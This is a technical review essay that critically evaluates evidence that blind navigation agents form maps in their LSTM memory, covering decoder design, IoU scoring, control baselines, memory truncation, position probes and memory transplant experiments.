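Detecting a collision takes only one step of memory. To look for a longer record of the building, Wijmans and colleagues trained a larger decoder to draw an occupancy map of the agent's surroundings from its memory at the end of an episode. Wijmans (2022), in *Emergence of Intelligent Navigation Behavior in Embodied Agents from Massive-Scale Simulation*, takes the emergence of maps to mean that one can decode a detailed occupancy grid from the agent's memory. Whether successful decoding shows that the memory contains a map depends on how much of the decoded map comes from the memory rather than the decoder.

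### From 3,072 numbers to a grid

The decoder's input is the agent's final memory, the same 3,072 numbers that the collision probe uses. Its output is an occupancy map of 96 × 96 cells, which keeps a fixed orientation instead of turning with the agent. The conversion has four stages:

1. Two fully connected layers turn the 3,072 numbers into 512, and then into 4,608.
2. The decoder rearranges these 4,608 numbers into 128 sheets of 6 × 6 cells. Each of these coarse cells corresponds to a block of 16 × 16 cells in the finished map.
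3. Four rounds of upsampling convolutions double the width and height of the sheets, from 6 to 12, 24, 48 and finally 96, and reduce their number to 16.
4. A last layer turns the 16 numbers at each cell into two scores, one for free and one for blocked.

A convolution computes each cell from its neighbours, using the same small set of weights everywhere on the grid. This suits repeated features such as straight walls, but an ordinary convolution has no information about a cell's position. The decoder's convolutions therefore also receive each cell's coordinates.

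The agent's LSTM has no grid, so all of this spatial structure belongs to the decoder. The decoder is also large, with about 4 million weights in its two fully connected layers alone, whereas the collision probe has 3,073 parameters in total.

To train the decoder, the researchers ran the trained agent through its training buildings and took 30 evenly spaced snapshots of its memory along each path, always including the last. The decoder learned to match the true floor plan by minimizing a focal loss, which for each cell is

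$$-\alpha\,(1-p)^2 \log p$$

where $p$ is the probability that the decoder assigns to the correct answer. If $p$ is already 0.9, the squared factor cuts the penalty to a hundredth, so training concentrates on cells that are still in doubt. The weight $\alpha$ is 0.75 for blocked cells and 0.25 for free ones, to correct for the unequal numbers of the two. The agent stays frozen, so it can't adapt its memory to make the map easier to draw.

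Wijmans and colleagues tested the decoder on the final memories from 5,000 episodes, in buildings new to both the agent and the decoder. They counted only cells within 2.5 m (ten forward moves) of the agent's path. On a straight walk of 10 m, the agent's body sweeps about 2 m² of floor, while the scored area is about 70 m². Knowing the path would therefore establish only that about 3% of this area is free. For the rest, the decoder has to rely on any information about obstacles in the memory and on what houses are usually like.

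### What the scores mean

Suppose the true map is a 5 × 5 grid with a corridor two cells wide, and the decoder draws the corridor one cell too far to the right. A # marks a blocked cell and a dot marks a free cell.

```
True map       Decoded map
# . . # #      # # . . #
# . . # #      # # . . #
# . . # #      # # . . #
# . . # #      # # . . #
# . . # #      # # . . #
```

The two corridors share 5 free cells and together cover 15, so the IoU for free space is 5/15, or 33%. The IoU for blocked space is 10/20, or 50%. The decoder labelled 15 of the 25 cells correctly, or 60%. The score therefore depends heavily on what the researcher counts. Wijmans and colleagues don't say whether they scored free space, blocked space or an average of the two.

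The decoder's average IoU was 32.5% with the trained agent's memory and 12.5% in the untrained-network control. If the decoded and true regions were equal in size, these scores would correspond to overlaps of 49% and 22% of each region's area.

A paired statistical test gave a p-value of at most 0.00001, but it treats the episodes as independent. The 5,000 episodes come from at most 18 buildings, because the agent trained in 72 of the 90 in Matterport3D. The researchers also used the validation data both to decide when to stop training the decoder and to score it, which probably raised the scores a little. Neither problem is likely to explain the 20-point gap, since both also apply to the control.

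The control's very low score is harder to explain. Filling the whole map with one class gives an IoU for that class equal to its share of the area. In the small example, a decoder that marked every cell as free would score 40% for free space, more than the decoder that found a corridor. Filling the map with the scored class would therefore beat the control's 12.5% if that class covered more than an eighth of the area, which seems likely for either free or blocked space so close to a path. The control's decoder may have scored badly partly because, with little information, it favoured the wrong class.

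Class-balanced accuracy, which gives free and blocked cells equal weight, would help here because a map that marks every cell the same scores 50%. Wijmans and colleagues report it only for an agent with a depth camera, which a later section covers. In that experiment, the untrained control scored close to 50%, but its IoU was higher than the blind agent's 32.5%. The blind agent's IoU is therefore hard to interpret on its own, and even its lead over its own control could be partly an effect of using IoU.

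Wijmans and colleagues show example maps of a good prediction, an average one and a very poor one. They report that the decoder sometimes makes large mistakes but is often right about places the agent never visited. For example, when the agent has walked close to one wall, the decoder tends to draw a second wall parallel to it, making a corridor.

### A wall the agent never touched

The decoder may have added the second wall, which is a simpler explanation than the agent having worked out the shape of the corridor. Suppose the agent walks 6 m in a straight line, brushing against a wall on its left, and its memory keeps only the route and the side on which it touched the wall. The decoder was trained on the floor plans of hundreds of buildings, where a long straight walk beside a wall often means a corridor. It can therefore add the right-hand wall at a typical distance, even though nothing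 in the episode revealed that wall.

Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that predictions about unseen places also depend on general knowledge of how buildings are laid out. They call the agent's memory "necessary but not sufficient" for decoding the maps.

Networks trained on floor plans can fill in unseen space without a navigation agent's memory. The network in *Occupancy Anticipation for Efficient Exploration and Navigation* (2020) infers which areas are free or blocked beyond what a camera with a depth sensor can see. In *Walk2Map*, Mura, Pajarola and colleagues (2021) predicted the floor plan of a room from only the path of a person walking in it. They point out that such a path shows only some of the places without walls or furniture, and "gives no direct evidence for their locations."

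Mura and colleagues' system draws the path as an image in which each cell's value depends on its distance from the path. One network uses this image to fill in the outline of the room, another places the doors, and a third places the furniture. They scored the results by F1, which combines the share of predicted cells that are correct with the share of true cells that the system found.

| Predicted feature | 51 simulated walks, F1 | 20 real walks, F1 |
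|---|---|---|
| Room interior | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Doors | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| Furniture | 0.78 | 0.70 |

For a single map with no tolerance for error, an F1 of 0.97 corresponds to an IoU of 94%. But Mura and colleagues counted a cell as correct if a matching cell lay within 0.25 m, the width of one grid cell. With that tolerance, the misplaced corridor in the example above would get a perfect score for free space.

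Their task was also easier in other ways. Each walk took place in a single room with right-angled walls, and the simulated rooms averaged 14 m². The simulated walker visited every part of the room, circled the furniture and went to each door, whereas the blind agent may cross several rooms on its way to a goal and explore little of each. The two sets of scores are therefore not comparable. However, *Walk2Map* shows that a decoder can produce a convincing floor plan from a path alone, so a convincing floor plan does not prove that the decoder's input was a map.

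### What the untrained network forgets

The untrained-network control probably doesn't solve this problem, because the random network is likely to retain less information about the path than the trained one. At every step, an LSTM multiplies each number in its cell memory by a forget gate, a value between 0 and 1, before adding new information. If the gate stays at 0.5, less than 0.1% of the original content is left after ten steps.

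Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, show that a unit needs a forget gate of about $1 - 1/T$ to retain information for around $T$ steps. Under standard initialization, random weights give gates near 0.5, which retain information for about two steps. Retaining it for 200 steps takes a gate of about 0.995. Some researchers raise the gate's bias, a constant that helps set its value, to 1 or 2 before training, but that extends the memory only to about four or eight steps. *Improving the Gating Mechanism of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) likewise describes the timescales of standard initialization as "sharply decaying."

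Wijmans and colleagues don't say how they initialized their network. If they used a standard method, the random network's final memory holds the last few positions and the goal, which it receives as an input at every step. The agent stops at the goal, so the last few positions are almost the same place as the goal. The control's decoder would then have information about the two ends of the trip and hardly any about the route between them.

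In that case, the 20-point gap shows that training made the agent remember more about its trip than a network that forgets almost everything. But the gap would appear whether the agent had learned to remember a floor plan or only its own route.

A fairer control would be a random network with its gate biases set as Tallec and Ollivier propose. They choose the biases at random so that different units retain information for different lengths of time, up to a chosen maximum. With a maximum of 2,000 steps, the limit for an episode, the network could retain traces of its whole path without having learned anything about buildings. If its decoder still did much worse than the trained agent's, forgetting would be less likely to explain the difference.

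### A decoder that receives the path

The most direct test would be to train the same kind of decoder on the agent's true path instead of its memory. Wijmans and colleagues don't report a score for such a decoder, and no one seems to have published one for any similar agent. Without that score, we can't tell whether 32.5% is higher than a decoder could get from the path alone.

The path used in the test could be either the line the agent traced across the floor or the full record of its inputs. The record includes every position, heading and action, so a decoder could also use it to work out where the agent hit something. The LSTM computes its memory only from this record, so the memory can't contain information about the building that the record lacks. A sufficiently powerful decoder with enough training data would therefore do at least as well with the record as with the memory. The comparison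 is informative only if the decoder is too limited to work out the whole layout from the record by itself.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, turn this idea into a general condition for saying that a network has learned a "world model," which for them means an internal representation of the state of the world. Let $x$ be the network's input, $f(x)$ its internal state and $g$ a simple decoder that reads a map from that state. The network has learned the map only if there is no comparably simple function $h$ for which

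$$h(x) = g(f(x))$$

Li and colleagues' definition requires the map to be easier to read from the network than from its input. They cite the blind agents as an example close in spirit to this definition, but the published decoder results don't show that the agents meet this condition.

Li and colleagues also require $g$ to be simple, because the success of a very complex decoder mostly reflects the input. They allow linear decoders and networks with a limited number of units. A decoder with 4 million weights and built-in spatial structure is hard to count as simple, and Wijmans and colleagues report a linear probe for collisions but no linear decoder for the floor plan.

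*Conditional probing* (2021) describes a way to measure what a representation adds to a baseline. For the blind agent, the baseline would be the path, and the researcher would train two decoders:

$$\text{gain} = \text{score}(\text{path},\ \text{memory}) - \text{score}(\text{path},\ \text{zeros})$$

Both decoders have the path, so a memory that only repeated it would produce no gain. A gain near zero would mean that the memory adds nothing the decoder can't get from the path. A large gain would suggest that the agent had already partly turned its experience into a layout. But if the path were only the line the agent traced, the gain could also come from remembered collisions, so the test should also include the full record of the agent's experience.

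### Layout, path or scattered facts

The decoder's results are compatible with at least three accounts of what the memory holds.

- **A stored layout.** The agent works out where walls and free space are during the episode and stores the result, including the far wall of the corridor.
- **A stored path.** The agent stores where it has been, and the decoder infers the walls.
- **Scattered obstacle facts.** The agent stores a few separate facts, such as where it was last blocked or which side a wall was on, without an overall arrangement. The decoder builds a plausible house around them.

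These accounts make different predictions, which researchers could test without retraining the agent.

| Test | Stored layout | Stored path | Scattered obstacle facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the memory to a decoder that has the line of the path | The map improves, even far from the path | Little or no change | The map improves around a few obstacles |
| Use a linear decoder | It still finds most walls | It finds the route at best | It finds a few blocked spots |
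| Train the decoder on buildings of another style | Untouched walls stay in place | Untouched walls move to suit the new style | Only the remembered obstacles stay in place |
| Lead the agent through one room by two routes | The two maps agree | Each map fits its own route | The maps agree only at obstacles met on both routes |

A stored path is the simplest of these explanations. A path plus knowledge of houses is enough to produce the parallel wall, and Wijmans and colleagues also found that a decoder can recover many of the agent's past positions from its memory, as the next section describes. But the explanations could all be true, since the agent might store its path, a few awkward obstacles and a rough layout of the room it is in.

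In Georgia Tech's article, Wijmans says of the experiment that "the result was mapping." The decoder alone doesn't support such a strong claim, because it was trained on floor plans that the agent never received. The agent's weights may also contain knowledge of how houses are laid out, and the agent could use it to infer the far wall of a corridor from its remembered path only when it has to choose a move. Such an agent could take sensible shortcuts without storing a floor plan in its memory, and it would still have a map by Wijmans and colleagues' working definition.

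## How far back the memory reaches and what it drops

The blind agent may store a layout, a path or a few facts about obstacles, but it can use them only while they remain in its memory. Wijmans and colleagues cut the agent's memory short to test how much of an episode it relies on. They then trained decoders to find out which parts of its past could be recovered.

### Cutting the memory short

At every step of this test, the researchers discard the agent's memory and rebuild it from the last $k$ observations only:

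$$(h_{t-k}, c_{t-k}) = (0, 0), \qquad (h_i, c_i) = \mathrm{LSTM}(o_i,\, h_{i-1},\, c_{i-1}) \ \text{ for } i = t-k+1, \dots, t$$

The agent chooses its next action from the rebuilt memory without changing its weights. If $k$ is 3 and the agent hit a wall five steps ago, the memory has no record of the collision.

The success rate was close to 0% at $k = 1$, and performance kept improving until $k$ reached about 1,000 steps, or roughly 89 m of travel. If the agent needed only short-term facts, such as whether it had just hit something, its performance would have leveled off at a small $k$.

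The result at $k = 1$ exaggerates how much the task depends on memory. The scripted agent that turns towards the goal and walks has no memory either, but it succeeds 12% of the time. The blind agent probably does worse because the test puts it in a situation it never met in training. Wijmans and colleagues argue that the agent still faces a valid episode with a different starting point, but they acknowledge that it might not have chosen the same actions from there. The coordinates also differ from training, where an empty memory always comes with a position of zero. In the test, a rebuilt memory can start anywhere in the building.

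*Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch, 2025) applied the same test to networks trained on simple control and copying tasks, with odd results. Cutting the history to one observation could hurt performance even in a task that involved balancing a pole on a cart, where the current observation is almost enough. In a task that required repeating the observation from ten steps earlier, one network scored 0.56 out of 1 with its normal memory and 0.98 when the researchers rebuilt the memory from the last 18 observations. Rebuilding the memory can therefore help or harm a network for reasons unrelated to how much history the task requires.

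Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues propose a measure that leaves the memory intact. They calculate how strongly a small change in each past observation would affect the network's later outputs, and use these sensitivities $w_t$ to compute an average lag:

$$\hat\rho = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,(T - t)}{\sum_t w_t}$$

Here $T$ is the current step. If only the observation from ten steps ago matters, the result is 10. But this measure can overstate how far back a task requires a network to remember. One network learned to repeat the observation from one step earlier almost perfectly, yet its average lag was 8.4 steps.

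Wijmans and colleagues avoided the mismatch by training new agents with a fixed budget from the start. These agents did better than the original agent at the same budget, and performance again tended to rise with $k$. Even the largest budget, 256 steps, didn't match an unlimited memory. Larger budgets required too much computation, since training with a budget of 128 already takes 128 times as much. Performance also dipped at some budgets. The researchers think this happened because a larger budget effectively makes the training batches larger, which can impair learning. The same problem may have held back the 256-step agent, so its shortfall doesn't prove that the task requires a longer memory.

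The 1,000-step figure also depends on episode length. Given the average shortest path and the agent's efficiency, a typical trip is around 20 m, which takes roughly 225 steps at the agent's average pace. A budget of 1,000 steps therefore covers most episodes in full, and the improvement just below 1,000 must come from a minority of long ones. The test suggests that the agent uses most of an episode's history, but it doesn't show that the agent's memory has a limit of 1,000 steps.

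A memory can reach far back without holding much. For example, an agent that has tried going left around an obstacle may need to remember only that fact, hundreds of steps later, to avoid trying it again.

### Where the agent has been

Wijmans and colleagues examined this history by training decoders to recover the agent's past positions from its memory. Each decoder takes the memory at step $t$ and predicts the displacement from the agent's present position, $s_t$, to its position $k$ steps earlier, $s_{t-k}$. They trained a separate decoder, a small three-layer network, for each value of $k$ up to 256, and tested the decoders in buildings that were new to both the agent and the decoders. As a baseline, they trained other decoders on memories taken from a different trajectory than the displacements to be predicted.

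At 100 steps back, the average error was 1.0 m with the correct memory and 3.2 m with a mismatched one. The researchers also report a relative error,

$$\frac{\lVert \hat{s}_{t-k} - s_{t-k} \rVert}{\lVert s_{t-k} - s_t \rVert}$$

where $\hat{s}_{t-k}$ is the predicted position. This was 0.55 with the correct memory and 1.0 with a mismatched one. The same error in metres counts for more when the agent has come back close to where it was. An error of 1 m gives a relative error of 0.2 if the past position is 5 m away, but 2 if it is only 0.5 m away.

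An average error of 1.0 m is small for a stretch in which the agent walks about 9 m, but the mismatched memory is a weak baseline. The correct memory can supply the agent's present position, which is one of its inputs, and a decoder could combine this with a rough step count to estimate an earlier position without any record of the route. For example, if the agent is 6 m ahead of its starting point after 150 steps and has made steady progress, it was about 2 m ahead 100 steps ago. Wijmans and colleagues don't report a decoder that receives only the present position and a step count, so it is unclear how much of the improvement over the baseline comes from remembering the route.

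### Why the future is harder to decode

Decoders of the same design can predict the agent's future positions only a short way ahead. At 10 steps they do better than the mismatched baseline, but the agent moves at most 2.5 m in that time, so they may need only its heading and the wall it is following. Over longer periods, their absolute error is about the same as the baseline's, and their relative error is worse.

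The cause is backtracking. Suppose the agent has just entered a dead end, and the decoder predicts that it will be 4 m farther on in 60 steps. By then the agent has turned back and is only 0.5 m from where it was. The error is at least 3.5 m, so the relative error is at least 7. A few such cases are enough to greatly inflate the average relative error.

Wijmans and colleagues argue that we shouldn't expect any decoder to predict these reversals from the memory. Training rewards the agent for arriving quickly, so it wouldn't enter a corridor if its memory already indicated that it would have to turn back. Any layout the memory holds apparently doesn't include dead ends the agent hasn't yet discovered.

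### Detours that are hard to recover

Backtracking also affects how well decoders can recover the past. Wijmans and colleagues define an excursion as a part of the path that roughly forms a loop. They labelled excursions by hand in 216 randomly chosen episodes from test buildings and found at least one in 62% of the episodes. Episodes had 0.95 excursions on average, and the average excursion was 101 steps, or 8.23 m, long.

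That comes to about 7.8 m of excursions per episode. A typical trip is about 7 m longer than the shortest path, so excursions may account for most of the extra distance. A second agent that starts with the first agent's memory tends to skip these excursions, as the next section describes.

The decoders recovered positions inside excursions less accurately than other positions. A separate decoder maps all the places the agent has visited, and in one example its output also had lower confidence for the excursion than for the rest of the path. Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the agent forgets excursions and remembers only what is relevant to reaching its goal.

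However, excursions would score worse even if the agent remembered them equally well, for two reasons. First, the researchers measured relative error, which rises when the agent returns close to an earlier position, as it does on every excursion. Second, they compared excursions only with stretches of path that contained none. Past positions are easiest to guess when the agent has made steady progress, and a decoder that has learned to expect steady progress will make mistakes on a loop. Reporting errors in metres and comparing only positions equally far from the agent would remove the first bias. Removing the second would require a baseline decoder that has the agent's present position but not its memory.

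### Selective forgetting or limited capacity

If the agent does forget excursions, it may be because they don't help it reach the goal, or because its memory can't hold everything. Wijmans and colleagues combine the two explanations, suggesting that limited memory forces the agent to choose what to keep.

Limited storage space alone is an unlikely explanation. A list of floor coordinates for a 225-step trip has 450 numbers, and one for 1,000 steps has 2,000, while the agent's memory holds 3,072. But an LSTM has to learn to store each position without overwriting earlier ones, which may be a much tighter constraint than the number of entries. Training could also limit how long the agent learns to retain information, because each round covers only 256 steps and the learning signal usually doesn't pass back to the previous round. But this limit applies to all positions, so it doesn't explain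 why excursions specifically would be lost.

*Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) provides better evidence that training can make a network drop what it doesn't need. Lambrechts and colleagues trained recurrent networks to estimate the future reward of each action. In one task, a sign at the start of a corridor shows which way to turn at the far end, 50 cells later. They added variables that drifted at random and had no bearing on the task, and repeatedly estimated during training how much information the memory held about each part of the environment. Information about the relevant variables increased, and information about the irrelevant ones decreased. Both trends continued long after the network had learned the best policy, so improving performance does not fully explain the forgetting.

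Dead ends are different because they are useful to remember. An agent that forgot the whole excursion might walk back in, so it makes sense to forget the exact path but remember that the corridor is closed. The position decoders can't distinguish forgetting only the path from forgetting the whole excursion. The hand-labelled episodes might make the distinction possible, because many contain more than one excursion. If the agent often repeats earlier excursions, it has probably also forgotten that the corridor is closed.

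Changing the task and the size of the memory would help to show whether the agent forgets excursions because it lacks capacity or because they don't help it reach the goal. If it lacks capacity, an agent with a larger LSTM should retain more of its excursions. If it forgets them because they don't help, an agent that sometimes has to return to a place it found on an excursion should retain them without any extra memory. Wijmans and colleagues call the agent's maps task-dependent, but they examined this forgetting in only one task, so their results are consistent with selective forgetting without establishing it.

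### Comparison with ForageWorld

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* studied memory over much longer episodes, in a simulated environment called ForageWorld. The agent lives on a 96 × 96 grid and sees only the 9 × 11 cells around it. It has to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators, and earns reward for keeping its health, food, drink and energy above half. Food runs out where the agent eats, so the agent has to move on and return later. Each episode takes place in a new arena and can last thousands of steps.

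The agent is a recurrent network with 512 units, trained with PPO and without a built-in model of the environment. In a new arena, it first walks in loops that return to its starting point, and later travels directly between places where it has found food. Across 7,978 decisions to return to a food patch, agents preferred patches they had visited recently and those where they had seen more food. Agents without recurrent memory got stuck in small loops and died sooner.

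The researchers used linear decoders to predict the agent's displacement from its present position to its past and future positions. The decoders did better than chance up to 50–100 steps into the past and future.

| | Blind agent | ForageWorld agent |
|---|---|---|
| Source of position information | An input at every step | An auxiliary loss during training |
| Size of memory | 3,072 numbers | 512 numbers |
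| Decoder | Three-layer network | Linear |
| Tested on | New buildings | The last quarter of each episode, after training on the rest |
| Past positions | Error of 1.0 m at 100 steps, against 3.2 m for the baseline | Better than chance up to 50–100 steps |
| Future positions | Better than the baseline at 10 steps, but not far ahead | Better than chance up to 50–100 steps |

The most important difference is the auxiliary loss, which trained the network to predict its position relative to the starting point, with the simulator supplying the correct answer. When the researchers removed this loss, decoding fell to chance. Tang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Forager* that the agent relied on privileged information about its global position. ForageWorld therefore doesn't show that reward alone produces a decodable record of position. Removing the loss had little effect on how the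 agents moved and reduced performance only in large arenas. Much of their behaviour evidently doesn't depend on the decoded information.

In an April 2026 article about *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, the researchers say that being able to decode the agent's future positions is a strong indicator of planning. But part of the result could come from the agent's present position, which the auxiliary loss trains the network to represent. The agent starts in the centre of a bounded arena. If it is now near the eastern edge, it was probably farther west 100 steps ago and will probably be farther west 100 steps from now. A decoder could use this to beat the study's average-displacement baseline even if the network held no record of the route and no plan. The ForageWorld agent also often travels between places it already knows late in an episode, which makes its future positions easier to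 predict than the blind agent's.

In *ForageWorld*, an earlier conference abstract, Badman, Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2025) wrote that clearer representations of past and future locations pointed to "the emergence of internal maps." But in the full paper, the group says that the agents don't yet use structured maps.

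## Giving one agent's memory to another

In his 1973 experiment on shortcuts, Emil Menzel carried a chimpanzee around a one-acre field and let it watch an experimenter hide up to 18 piles of food. When the chimpanzee was released several minutes later, it recovered most of the food along a route close to the shortest possible, according to a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants.

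Wijmans and colleagues built an artificial version with two blind agents. The first agent travels from a starting point S to a target T. The researchers then copy its final memory into a second agent, which would otherwise start with an empty one:

$$(h_0,\, c_0)^{\text{second}} = (h_{\text{end}},\, c_{\text{end}})^{\text{first}}$$

The second agent has to travel from S to T, as the first agent did, or from T back to S. It uses the same coordinates as the first agent, so a position stored in the memory still refers to the same place.

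Both agents have the same inputs, network design, training buildings and reward, but the second agent has its own weights. It learns them over many trips, each starting with a memory left by the first agent. No gradient or reward passes back to the first agent, so it isn't trained to store information in a form that another network can use. The test buildings are new to both agents.

### Why the gain is 13 points rather than 22

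On the trip from S to T, the second agent's SPL was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first agent. The second agent took more direct paths and rarely followed walls. The best sighted agent known at the time, which had colour and depth cameras, had an SPL of 84%, so Wijmans and colleagues called a blind agent's memories "as valuable as having vision." But the sighted agent was entering each building for the first time, while the second agent had the first agent's memory of a completed trip.

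The fairer comparison is with other second agents. The researchers trained one control group that started with an empty memory and another that started with an untrained network's memory of the same path. The two groups performed about equally well. Second agents that started with the trained agent's memory beat both by about 13 points in SPL and 4 points in success rate.

The controls' SPL was therefore about 72%, nine points above the first agent's, even though one control also starts with an empty memory. Wijmans and colleagues write that the first and second agents differ only in their initial memory, but the details of their method include two other differences.

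The researchers dropped about 50 of the 1,008 test episodes because the first agent never reached T and so left no completed trip to repeat. Those failures count as zeros in the first agent's SPL, which would be about 66% without them.

The two agents also differ in their starting heading. The first agent's heading is zero at the start of every trip, by definition. The second agent starts at S facing the way the first agent faced when it stopped at T, and it receives this angle as an input. The angle gives it some information about the earlier trip even if its memory is empty. For example, if T is straight ahead of S and the first agent stopped there facing right, the first agent probably came in from the left, which suggests a way around whatever lies between S and T. Wijmans and colleagues say that on the outward trip the heading doesn't indicate which way to set off, though it could still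 give a little help later on.

| Navigator, from S to T | SPL |
|---|---|
| First agent, all episodes | 62.9% |
| First agent, completed episodes only | About 66% |
| Second agent, empty memory or untrained network's memory | About 72% |
| Second agent, trained agent's memory | 85.0% |

Removing the failures explains about three of the nine points. The heading may explain some of the other six, but the researchers don't report how much. The second agent also trained only on trips that the first agent had completed, which may have helped.

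None of this affects the 13-point gain, because all the second agents had the same headings and the same selection of episodes. They also all received their own position and the goal's coordinates, so path integration can't explain why one group did better than the others. The extra information must have come from the first agent's memory.

The group that started with an empty memory did no better than the group given the untrained network's memory. An empty memory contains nothing to ignore, so having to learn to ignore a useless memory probably didn't lower the other group's score.

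As with the map decoder, the comparison with an untrained network shows little about what the trained agent's memory contains, because an untrained network probably forgets most of the path. The useful information in the trained agent's memory could be a floor plan or just a good record of the path.

Second agents with the trained agent's memory did as well on the return trip from T to S as from S to T, within the margin of error. This is slight evidence against a stored list of moves, because an agent using one to return would have to reverse the order of the moves and the direction of every turn. A stored list of positions would work equally well both ways.

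### Skipping detours and crossing new ground

On a second trip, an agent can leave out loops with only a topological graph, but cutting corners points to a metric map. To find out how the second agent saved distance, Wijmans and colleagues compared its path with the first agent's using a version of the Chamfer distance, a measure of how far apart two sets of points are:

$$D(A, B) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_j\, d(a_i, b_j)$$

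Here $a_1, \dots, a_n$ are the points on path $A$, $b_j$ are the points on path $B$, and $d$ is the shortest walkable distance between two points. The measure finds the nearest point on $B$ for each point on $A$ and averages the distances. It depends on the order of the paths, which makes it useful here:

- $D(\text{second}, \text{first})$ is large if the second agent walks where the first one didn't. The researchers call this free space inference.
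- $D(\text{first}, \text{second}) - D(\text{second}, \text{first})$ is large if the first agent visited places that the second one skipped. They call this excursion removal.

Suppose T is 8 m down a corridor from S. Halfway there, the first agent enters a side corridor, hits a dead end after 3 m and comes back. The second agent walks straight to T. The first path is 14 m long, and 6 m of it is in the side corridor, at an average of 1.5 m from the second path. $D(\text{first}, \text{second})$ is therefore 6 × 1.5/14, or 0.64 m. Every point on the second path is also on the first, so $D(\text{second}, \text{first})$ is zero.

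Suppose S and T are opposite corners of an empty 4 m by 3 m room. The first agent walks 7 m along two walls, and the second walks 5 m along the diagonal.

| Shortcut | $D(\text{first}, \text{second})$ | $D(\text{second}, \text{first})$ | Excursion removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the side corridor | 0.64 m | 0 m | 0.64 m |
| Cuts across the room | 1.20 m | 0.86 m | 0.34 m |

In the second case, the first agent never made an excursion, yet the excursion-removal score is well above zero, so the score also reflects some corner-cutting. It also depends on how points are counted. If every step counts as a point, as the formula suggests, turning around at the end of the side corridor adds 18 points at the farthest spot and raises the first score from 0.64 m to 0.97 m.

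Excursion removal from S to T was 0.52 m with the trained agent's memory, 0.21 m with an empty memory and 0.23 m with the untrained network's memory. The results for the return trip were almost the same. The trained agent's memory clearly helps the second agent leave out parts of the first path, and much of what it leaves out is probably excursions, since they are so common. The controls also scored above zero. If they had wandered as much as the first agent, the two averages would have roughly cancelled out, so the controls must also have taken somewhat more direct paths, which is consistent with their higher SPL.

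The evidence that the second agent crosses areas the first never visited is weaker. Wijmans and colleagues measured $D(\text{second}, \text{first})$ in episodes where the first agent's SPL was below its average, since a path that is already short can't be improved much. The second agent was 0.32 m from the first agent's path on average, and 0.55 m on the return trip. The researchers conclude that the memory also supports inferences about places the first agent never visited, for example that an agent can cut diagonally across a room.

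The paper doesn't report either figure for the controls. A second agent with an empty memory would also stray from the first path, if only because it got lost, and might stray farther. An average of 0.32 m could also arise without a shortcut. The first agent stays close to walls and the second one doesn't, so the second could produce almost the same average by following the same wall 0.3 m farther out. The example of the diagonal shows that the second agent can cross new ground, but the averages don't show how often this happens or how much distance it saves.

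Wijmans and colleagues suggest that the second agent takes shortcuts partly because the first agent's memory has dropped its detours. Suppose the memory holds a chain of positions from S to T, without the 6 m that the first agent spent in the side corridor. An agent that follows this chain will walk past the side corridor even if the memory doesn't record that the corridor is closed. This shortcut requires a record of a successful path with the detours removed, but not a floor plan.

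To test this explanation, researchers could train a new second agent that receives the first agent's positions, with the loops cut out, instead of its memory. If the new agent also reached an SPL of about 85%, the path without loops would be enough to explain the result. Wijmans and colleagues don't report such a control.

### Navigating with the position sensor switched off

In a further test, Wijmans and colleagues set the second agent's position and heading inputs to zero, so it had to navigate using only the first agent's memory and its own previous action. This is path integration, or dead reckoning, with the added difficulty of collisions. The second agent has to avoid walls because, without position readings, it cannot detect that it has hit one, and its estimate of its own position will be wrong from then on.

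The researchers had to change the reward to make this trainable:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 2.5 \times \text{Success} & \text{if the agent stops} \\ 10\,\dfrac{d_t - d_{t+1}}{d_0} + 0.25\,(e_t - e_{t+1}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $d_t$ is the walkable distance to the goal, $d_0$ is that distance at the start, and $e_t$ is the angle between the agent's heading and the shortest path. Dividing by $d_0$ makes the total reward for progress the same on long and short trips. Without this division, the network was much worse at estimating its future reward. The second term rewards turning the right way, because the agent almost always starts the return trip facing away from its goal and had trouble learning to turn around.

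The second agent often succeeded when the shortest path was up to about 5 m. The return trip was easier, since the agent could make progress just by turning around and walking forward. Its starting heading didn't help in this way on the outward trip.

A 5 m trip takes at least 20 forward moves, and the agent has to stop within 0.2 m of the goal, so the memory must contain the goal's location fairly precisely. It may not need to contain much else, because short trips tend to have fewer obstacles and the first agent received the goal's coordinates at every step. The researchers report this test only for the trained agent's memory. An untrained network's memory probably also retains the goal's coordinates, so repeating the test with that memory would show how many short trips an agent can complete without a record of the building.

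### A memory that another network has learned to read

The transplant shows that the first agent's memory contains information a navigator can use to shorten a trip. This is stronger evidence than a decoded floor plan, because the second agent is never trained to predict floor plans and its success is measured by how well it navigates. But like a decoder, the second agent was trained to read the memory, and it may have learned to use information that the first agent ignores.

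The experiment also doesn't show that the first agent would take the shortcut itself. Menzel tested the animal he had carried, but the first agent never makes a second trip. Returning it to S with its memory intact would not be a fair test, because in training it always started with an empty memory. It might fail because the situation was unfamiliar rather than because it lacked a map.

Training can also shape a memory so that another agent can use it. In *Learning with a Mole*, Bono, Antsfeld and colleagues (2023) passed a sighted agent's memory to blind agents and backpropagated gradients from the blind agents' training to the sighted agent. The sighted agent passes on its memory every 3 m along its path, and the blind agents learn to imitate the shortest paths from there to points 3 to 5 m away. The researchers removed most points that could be reached by walking almost straight. They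 argue that the agents receiving the memory have to be blind, because agents with cameras could learn to avoid obstacles as they came into view and ignore the memory.

Bono and colleagues then trained decoders to draw floor plans from the sighted agents' memories. They scored each plan by IoU and by whether it contained a path to places reachable in the real building. A plan with too few walls would do well on this second measure, so they also calculated a path score that penalises paths of the wrong length.

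| Training of the sighted agent | IoU | Reachable places with a path on the decoded plan | Path score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 31.0% | 37.9% | 10.1 |
| Blind second agents and imitation of shortest paths | 19.8% | 66.5% | 14.7 |

The less accurate floor plans were more useful for finding a path, so a decoder's IoU is a poor guide to how much a memory helps with navigation. Giving the memory to another agent measures this more directly.

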